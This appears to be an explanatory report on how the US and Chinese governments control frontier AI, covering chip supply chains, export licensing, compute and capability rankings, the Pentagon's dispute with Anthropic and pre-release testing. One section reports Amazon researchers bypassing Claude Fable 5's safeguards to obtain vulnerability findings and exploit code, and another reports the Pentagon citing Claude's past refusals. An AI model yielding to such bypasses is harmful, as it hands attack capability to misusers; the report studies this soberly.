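# State control of frontier AI: national programmes, export controls and espionage

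## What counts as a state-aligned AI programme, and why do chips matter to it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at a given date. A small number of companies build such models, most of them American or Chinese, and both countries' governments now treat the models as a matter of national power. Both governments buy the models, fund some of the research, delay some releases, and try to keep rivals from getting what they need to build their own. The American effort to block rivals has focused mostly on the specialised chips used to train and run models. The United States imposed broad limits on the sale of these chips to China in October 2022 and last rewrote its rules in November 2026.

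A state-aligned AI programme is a developer whose work a government owns, funds, directs, or can restrict for national purposes. This definition is broad, so calling a programme state-aligned means little without specifying how involved the government is.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". For now the two terms mean the same thing, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

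### What goes into a frontier model

Developers need chips, data, algorithms, skilled staff and electricity. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) treats data, algorithms and computing power as the three technical inputs, with people needed for all of them. Data is the text, code and images the model learns from. Algorithms are the model's design and training procedure. Computing power, or compute, is the processing power that carries out the procedure, measured in operations or numbers of chips. Staff matter more than a list of inputs suggests, because the researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had roughly the same data and compute as their predecessors. Electricity matters because the chips sit together in data centres, and in 2023 a large one could already draw more than 100 megawatts.

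A model starts as a very long list of numbers, called weights, which at first encode nothing useful. During training, chips run data through the model, compare its predictions with the actual data, and adjust the weights so that the next prediction is slightly better. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and work through problems. The developer ends up with a file of weights, and anyone who has that file and enough chips can run the model.

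Running a model, or inference, means giving it a question and computing an answer from weights that no longer change. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but a popular model answers so many questions that most AI compute goes on inference. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its own AI workload. A country short of chips therefore struggles to train a frontier model, and if it obtained one another way, it would still struggle to serve it to millions of users.

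### How deeply a government can be involved

A government can buy from an AI developer, fund it, regulate its releases, direct its research, or own it. These roles are listed roughly in order of how many decisions they shift from the company to the state, starting with the fewest.

The US Department of Defense is a customer of several AI companies. In July 2025 it signed up Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to develop AI workflows for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). On 31 August 2026 it announced that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had joined Google's Gemini on its department-wide AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Buying a service hardly makes the seller a state-aligned programme, since the seller can refuse the terms, but large customers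 do ask for changes to the product. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on Pentagon contract records that the news site The Intercept sued for, including a document that described specialised OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates" in some military uses. OpenAI said this was a Pentagon draft and that it had rejected the wording. A Pentagon lawyer first confirmed the document and then withdrew the confirmation, after which the Pentagon agreed that no active contract contains the phrase (TechRadar, 2026, *The Pentagon reportedly asked OpenAI to provide an AI*). OpenAI has not published the full contract, so outsiders cannot verify this.

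The European Union acts as a funder through its EuroHPC programme, which pays for public supercomputers and gives researchers and smaller companies time on them. The United States and Britain run comparable schemes. Governments that fund AI this way decide who gets to run experiments, but mostly let the recipients choose which ones. The money has gone mainly to people who could not otherwise afford the machines and whose work is well away from the frontier.

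In 2026 the United States moved furthest on government power over the release of models. On 2 June the president signed an order asking companies to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. In *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, Cameron (2026) described the order as a sharp change of position. Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a binding letter. It barred any foreign national, inside or outside the country and including Anthropic's own employees, from using the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood the government to be worried about a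 method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. It called the method narrow and said other public models could find the same software flaws.

Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). In the same weeks, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). By 13 October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was calling the arrangement a de facto model licensing system whose framework the administration had not yet published.

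The letter might not have survived in court. Mayer Brown lawyers found no precedent for treating access to a model over a network as an export (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, Mondaq, 2026), and an Anthropic customer had already sued to overturn the directive. Still, the models were unavailable for more than two weeks. On that evidence, every American frontier developer counts as a state-aligned programme at least to the degree that the US government can stop a release, regardless of the developer's contracts.

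A government directs research when it chooses the problems. In the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, the Department of Energy selects scientific challenges and has its national laboratories work on them with AI, with private developers as partners. The programme directs how scientists use models more than how companies build frontier ones. A government has still more control when it owns the developer. The government of Abu Dhabi owns the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, so it appoints the institute's leaders and funds it. Falcon has trailed the leading models, which come from commercial companies.

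The phrase "government-linked" is too broad because it covers all of these cases. Anthropic became a Pentagon contractor in July 2025, and eleven months later another department ordered it to withdraw its best products. Other ties are looser, such as the voluntary White House accord that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, have signed on controlling their models. No law requires the steps they agreed to on 3 December 2026, which were to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a first meeting of a board committee on compliance by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

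One way to tell these arrangements apart is by what happens when the company refuses. A supplier that turns down a customer loses a sale, while a signatory that leaves the accord takes a political risk of unknown size. A developer that ignores an export order breaks the law, and a manager who defies a state owner will probably be dismissed.

### The chip supply chain

AI chips reach a developer through a sequence of specialised firms, and several stages have very few of them.

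1. Design. Engineers lay out the circuits of the chip. Nvidia, an American company, dominates the design of chips for AI data centres, though Google and some other large buyers also design their own.
2. Lithography machines. These print the circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that makes machines for it.
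3. Fabrication. A factory turns blank silicon wafers into working chips over many rounds of printing, etching and coating. TSMC of Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, with Samsung of South Korea a distant second.
4. High-bandwidth memory. The processor needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so manufacturers stack memory chips vertically and place them right beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory.
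5. Packaging. A plant mounts processor and memory together as a single component. TSMC leads here too, and contract packagers such as ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States take some of the work.
6. Servers. Assemblers put several packaged chips into a machine with networking, power and cooling. Foxconn and Quanta, both Taiwanese, build many of them, and Dell and Supermicro sell them under their own names. Buyers have more choice here than at any earlier stage.
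7. Data centres. Operators connect thousands of servers so that they can work on one training run. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the business of renting this capacity out, and most AI developers are their customers, partners or subsidiaries.

The early stages of the supply chain depend on one another. TSMC makes Nvidia's best chips, and it cannot make them without ASML's machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Nobody can replace a supplier like that quickly, so a government with influence over one has considerable leverage. The United States has therefore extended its rules along the chain. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 puts conditions on chip designers, fabricators and packaging firms as well as sellers.

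### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why compute suits a government that wants to exert control.

Compute is detectable because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, housed in buildings that can cover several football fields and need cooling plant and power lines to match. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting the power, and capacity in use by one user is unavailable to anyone else. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Finally, only a few suppliers make the chips.

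The paper rates the other inputs, and the trained model itself, on the same four properties:

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Few suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled staff | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Sastry and colleagues based these ratings on judgement rather than measurement, but the contrast at the top of the table is hard to dispute. Once someone has published an algorithm, anyone can copy it, and withdrawing the original does not remove the copies. The US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s.

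Model weights are expensive to produce, but like algorithms and unlike chips, they cost almost nothing to copy. A thief who copies the file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and a government cannot recall the copies. A single copy is also hard to find because it runs on comparatively little hardware. Stealing a shipment of chips leaves a detectable loss, and the new owner can run only as much work as those chips allow.

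American rules have lately followed the same division. In January 2025 the Biden administration created a control on the export of certain model weights. The Trump administration never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule abolished it while widening the controls on chips, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The June letter to Anthropic concerned a third case, a model that stays on American servers while foreigners use it over a network. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks whether the export in such a case would be the weights, the act of answering or the capability itself, a question that does not arise when processors are shipped abroad.

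None of the four properties is absolute. A satellite can spot a data centre without revealing what its chips are computing, and an operator might hide one underground or inside another industrial site. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of chips, so chip counts become less informative over time. Some dangerous specialised models need little compute. Excluding people from using a chip also depends on its holder's willingness to exclude them. A data centre in a third country can rent its machines to a customer who could not lawfully buy them, without any chip crossing a border. The Bureau of Industry and Security stated that the purpose of the November rule was to close that route (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

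### The vocabulary of export licensing

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls. An export licence is its permission to send a controlled item to a particular recipient for a particular use. Whether a seller needs one depends on the item, the destination and the customer. A foreign owner can also need a licence to ship the item on to another country or transfer it to someone else in the same country. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), before November 2026 a licence was required to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, and to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever that company operated.

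The chance of getting an export licence depends on which review policy BIS applies. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses an application unless there is a strong reason to grant it, which in practice comes close to a ban. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application on its merits. From 2022, BIS applied a presumption of denial to exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. On 15 January 2026, it moved a range of somewhat less advanced chips to case-by-case review with strict conditions, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

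The Entity List names organisations to which nobody may ship controlled goods without a licence. Because it applies to specific customers, a listed company can lose access to items that an unlisted company in the same country may still buy freely.

The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. If TSMC uses American software or equipment to make a chip in Taiwan, the US can claim authority over where that chip is sent, even if it never enters the United States. Much of the chip supply chain is in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, so US controls would cover far less of it without this rule.

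## Who controls frontier models and computing power today?

American companies make the highest-scoring AI models and own most of the world's AI chips. Chinese companies come second on both counts. Most estimates put their models less than a year behind, but the companies hold only about 5–10% of the world's AI computing power. The American companies that own the most chips are mostly not the ones with the best models, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute.

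### The top of the rankings

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale allows comparisons between models from different years, even when the newest ones score near the maximum on older tests. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, combines nine evaluations of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge in its Intelligence Index.

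According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 led its index for about a year from March 2023, and the longest lead since then lasted a little over three months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 ranked second when it came out in November 2025. It now ranks 61st of 240 models on Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page, with a score of 152, while the top model scores 173. The top Chinese scores in Epoch's data up to June 2026 were 153.2 for Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max and 152.7 for GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai. Comparing these scores with today's 173 would overstate the Chinese lag, because developers in both the United States and China have released newer models since June.

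The Artificial Analysis ranking of 7 June 2026, which MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) reproduces, had these eight companies at the top, each listed here with its best model:

| Company | Country | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 | 60.2 |
| Google | US | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57.2 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7 Max | 56.6 |
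| MiniMax | China | MiniMax M3 | 54.7 |
| Xiaomi | China | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 |
| xAI | US | Grok 4.3 | 53.2 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 |

American companies held the first three places, but Alibaba was only 0.6 points behind Google, and half of the eight were Chinese. All of these models now have successors. In a newer Artificial Analysis ranking, which covers only office work and includes models from November 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is eleventh with 1,746 points, between Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (1,753) and Claude Sonnet 5.5 (1,742). The margins of error are more than ±20 points, so these three scores are too close to rank reliably.

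### How far behind are the Chinese models?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models three to eight months behind the best American ones. DeepSeek's own technical paper put its V4 Pro model three to six months behind the best models, which the Council on Foreign Relations found roughly consistent with other estimates of a seven-month American lead. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), ran a suite of benchmarks on the same model in April 2026, compared the result with the best publicly released American and Chinese models over time, and put the lag at about eight months. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the lag was four to seven months, for cyber tasks only.

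Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on 16 June 2026, and it has an Epoch score of 152.7. A Google model released on 18 November 2025 had scored 153, so GLM-5.2 reached about the same level seven months later.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. CAISI included held-out benchmarks, whose questions are not public, so developers cannot have trained on them. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) reports that some of DeepSeek's supporters saw bias in that choice, and that a popular Hacker News thread called the evaluation a hit piece. The critics have a point, because outsiders cannot easily rerun a private test and CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the result. But developers can train for public benchmarks more easily and choose which ones to report, so CAISI's estimate of eight months is probably closer to the truth than DeepSeek's three.

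The lag also differs by subject, which an index that averages over many subjects hides. Doolpa reports that CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 32% on a set of 285 hacking challenges, estimated from a subset, against 46% for Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI had seen a similar pattern a few months earlier with Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. Kimi was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but CAISI found only a modest improvement on the earlier DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber tasks and mathematics.

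A gap can also look tiny when it is measured by users' votes rather than in time. On the Arena leaderboard, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Rogelberg (2026), reporting on Stanford's annual AI Index, wrote that China had nearly closed the gap on this measure. The site *US vs China*, citing the Stanford report, puts the gap at 2.7 percentage points for March 2026. Both models can answer many everyday questions well, so voters may barely notice a difference that would decide whether a model can finish a hard programming job.

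The estimated lag also depends on the date, because it grows until the next Chinese release and then drops. The Council on Foreign Relations thought the gap might be widening in April 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI both announced models well ahead of their predecessors. None of these estimates can include a model that a company has built but not shown to anyone.

Finally, the scores are imprecise. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its 90% interval for Google's March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro runs from 142.6 to 147.3, a range equal to about four months of progress at that rate. Estimates of a four-month lag and an eight-month lag may therefore disagree less than they seem to. The evidence supports a lag of roughly six to eight months in mid-2026 but doesn't establish its cause.

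### Compute by country

The difference in compute is much larger. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues collected public data on more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. They found that the United States had about 75% of the total performance and China had 15%. Germany, Japan and France, which have long been strong in scientific supercomputing, had marginal shares. Over the same period, companies' share of the performance rose from about 40% to about 80% as the share owned by governments and universities shrank, so a government that wants frontier-scale compute now mostly has to get it from a company.

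That count covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, and it included Chinese systems only if the researchers could verify them. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used later data from the same project, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

Epoch AI has since turned to counting chips. It estimates how many each manufacturer has sold, mainly from revenue and average prices, and then divides them among buyers. For Nvidia's chips, it relies on the company's statements about its largest customers, analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. It assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers.

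To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them into "H100-equivalents". It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit ignores differences in memory and software, which Epoch AI says can make one chip more useful than another with the same rating.

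China's share on the newest figures depends on how one counts:

- By location, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives these figures, published in October 2026 and drawn from customs records and estimates of domestic production.
- By owner, Chinese companies held just over 5% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).
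- By electrical power, China's share is about 11%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* takes this number from the same Epoch ownership data.

Smuggling accounts for part of the difference between the first two, because the ownership count leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The world total was then about 20 million, so adding the median would raise the Chinese share from 5% to between 8% and 9%.

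Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. This is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.1 kilowatts for the machines OpenAI rents. Horinger has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

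None of the three figures includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If a Chinese company rents servers in Malaysia from an American cloud provider, they count towards Malaysia's total by location and the American company's by ownership. Epoch works out the size of data centres partly from satellite images of their cooling equipment, so its data-centre count can miss a well-hidden site. The site's chips still appear in the world total if the manufacturer reported the sale, but outsiders don't know who has them.

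The totals also go out of date quickly. The compute in newly sold chips has been doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In the third quarter of 2026, the American chip company Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, or a tenth of all the compute the industry had sold by the end of 2025.

### Owners and users

Five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Google alone owned about a quarter. *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear.

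In September 2026 Epoch published estimates of who uses the chips. For the end of 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these median figures, in H100-equivalents:

| AI developer | Compute used | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6% |
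| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 4% |

The shares in the last column are calculated from the medians and a world total for chips already in operation. That total is lower than the 20 million sold because installation takes time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates it at about 16 million if chips start operating one quarter after sale, and about 12 million if they start two quarters after.

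The five developers together used 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of 16 million or 51% of the lower total. Counting rented capacity as the user's therefore reduces the top five's share from 71% to between 38% and 51%, and removes Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle from the list.

Part of that fall comes from counting only the AI labs inside Google and Meta, which also use many chips to choose which advertisements and posts to show users. Google says about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, which leaves roughly 2.5 million H100-equivalents for its own use, and Meta owned about 2.3 million. Counting all of this compute, rather than only the labs' share, would give the five companies about 42% of all the compute sold. This estimate is rough, since Microsoft or Amazon may use more chips internally than SpaceXAI does.

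The country totals change less with the counting method. By location, the United States and China together have 82%. By owner, the five American giants and all Chinese companies have at least 76%, and the two countries' full share is higher because that sum omits smaller American owners. Nobody has published a full count by the user's country, and Epoch's user estimates don't yet cover Chinese developers. But if a Chinese company rents chips in the United States, counting them as China's leaves the combined share unchanged. Counting chips that American or Chinese companies rent in third countries by user would raise it.

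Estimates of who uses the chips are less certain than estimates of who owns them. For OpenAI, Epoch converted the company's disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of use at the end of 2025 into chips, and a separate calculation from its cloud spending gave an only slightly lower figure. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the Anthropic estimate starts from a memo in which OpenAI told investors how much capacity it thought Anthropic had, and OpenAI had some reason to understate this. Epoch found the figure consistent with a large Amazon campus built for Anthropic, though Anthropic's reported cloud spending for the year suggests a wider gap between the two companies.

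Neither way of counting predicts the capability rankings very well. Meta's lab used almost as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, but Anthropic led the June 2026 index and no Meta model made the top thirteen. Alibaba came fourth even though all Chinese companies together officially owned less compute than any one of Google, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. Developers evidently differ a lot in how capable a model they can build with a given amount of compute.

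Owners and users also control different things. The user decides what to train, while the owner can refuse to renew the contract or keep the next batch of chips for itself. SpaceXAI, for example, owns the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, but Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as its user. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, which makes it dependent on a direct competitor. All the leading owners and users outside China are American companies, so these contracts move control between companies under US jurisdiction.

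## How does the United States government obtain and steer frontier AI?

The US government owns no frontier developer, and federal law does not require companies to get approval before releasing a model. The government obtains and influences frontier models through contracts, testing agreements, export orders, voluntary pledges, and offers of federal data and computing time. It also has emergency powers over industry, though these are narrower than they sound. Much of the evidence about the strength of these tools comes from Anthropic's experience, because the government used several of them on the company in 2026.

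### Buying models

The Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were worth up to $200 million each, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a research brief for Congress. Anthropic has since agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent chips, so the contract gives the Pentagon little financial leverage over the company.

The contracts matter more for the access they give the military. Defence and intelligence agencies have reportedly used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Some of this work needs classified networks, which carry secret material and are isolated from the public internet. Anthropic said in June 2024 that it was the first company to put frontier models on such networks.

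Anthropic lost that position. By 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. Anthropic was not among them because it had fallen out with the Pentagon over what the military could do with Claude.

### The dispute over Claude

MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* explains that the Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful uses", and that Anthropic objected to two, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic argued that today's models are too unreliable to run weapons without human control and would endanger soldiers and civilians. It also argued that mass surveillance of Americans violates their fundamental rights. Better models could eventually resolve the objection to autonomous weapons, but not the objection to surveillance.

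The Pentagon's case was about who decides during an operation. According to the law firm Steptoe in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate at a critical moment. As evidence, it cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a potential military operation would violate its terms of use.

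After the talks failed, President Trump told federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk. He made the formal determination on 3 March under two laws, a section of the US military code (10 U.S.C. § 3252) and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Unlike ending a contract, a designation lets the Pentagon bar its contractors and subcontractors from using Claude in their work for it.

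Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, with opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation under the military code was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. Her order permanently blocked the measures challenged in her court but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier. Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* that the government may reject a supplier's terms as a customer, but may not use its other powers to punish the supplier for refusing or for criticising it in public.

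The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the FASCSA designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority considered only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and it resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was involved. It did not dispute the California finding that Anthropic had no bad motive, but it read FASCSA as not requiring one, so it was enough that Claude could fail the military in an emergency. The dissenting judge thought FASCSA required malicious intent.

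The appeals ruling has implications for any developer that trains and updates its own models. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The court still found a risk because Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court also relied on Claude's past refusals, even though Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

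Varona (2026) reported on 15 October, in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, that Anthropic had asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Seventeen former national security officials backed the request five days later. They objected that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before formally making it, and that he had skipped the required steps of identifying a threat and considering alternatives. They also warned that developers would hesitate to limit how their models are used if the Pentagon could respond this way. They noted that the Pentagon remained interested in Anthropic's Mythos model for its cyber abilities, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the company is too risky to use.

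As of 13 November 2026, the FASCSA designation remained in effect while Anthropic contested it, so contractors that rely on Claude for federal work still faced legal risk despite the California ruling.

The administration has made the Pentagon's position general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system that the military depends on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, as far as the law allows, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. They must also update their procurement so that they can quickly adopt the best models from several suppliers. This last requirement may strengthen the government's bargaining position the most, because an agency with several usable models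 can drop one with little disruption.

### Testing before release

The government also has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release, through CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. Developers will often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. Testers need these versions because they can learn little about whether a model could write an attack if it refuses to try.

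The executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a second system centred on cyber abilities. It works like this:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for how well a model can carry out cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
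3. A developer can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
4. The developer and the government can then choose together which partners get early access, for example companies that run critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to selected partners, so the government gets access first even when a company plans no public launch. An earlier draft of the order called for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Early access gives agencies time to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have the same tools. The order also set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.

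Formally, this arrangement gives the government information and time, but no veto. The order states that nothing in its section on model releases authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. Outsiders have had trouble checking how the arrangement works in practice. On 9 September a coalition of advocates was still asking the president to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

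### Why Claude Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence.

The government's order therefore caused the suspension, although it did not tell Anthropic to cut off Americans. A company able to check its users' nationality, which Anthropic could not do, could obey a similar order and keep serving its American customers.

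The government acted on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit reproduced it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

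Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But if it is right, the order withheld an ability that attackers could already get elsewhere, including from a Chinese model that the US government could not withdraw. Much less of the government's side is public. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic said on 12 June that officials had so far given it only verbal evidence. The administration's broader worry was that military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia could misuse the models, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*.

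To resolve the matter, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and users got the models back the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to the German broadcaster DW. Officials therefore used a power the June executive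 order did not mention to gain influence over models Anthropic had not yet built.

Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. It also argued that withdrawing every model with a narrow weakness of this kind would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can yet prevent such bypasses completely.

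### Choosing who gets the strongest models

Before the government intervened, Anthropic had chosen to limit who could use Mythos. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported that the company first gave the model only to a group of key partners so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. After the June order, Anthropic needed the government's agreement to restore access. When the controls ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on wider access for its American and foreign partners.

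OpenAI accepted a similar limit without a binding order. At the White House's request, it first released GPT-5.6 only to a few partners that the government had approved. The company said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

His distinction is useful because testing shows what a model can do, while the customer list determines who benefits from it. An approved company can repair its software months before a competitor or a foreign ally can. Officials may have good security reasons for their choices, but it is hard to tell those reasons from favouritism when the process is unpublished.

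When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI said it decided this under its own safety framework, after the model reached the framework's highest level of cyber risk. The restriction is therefore closer to Anthropic's first Mythos release than to the government-approved list for GPT-5.6.

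### The White House accord

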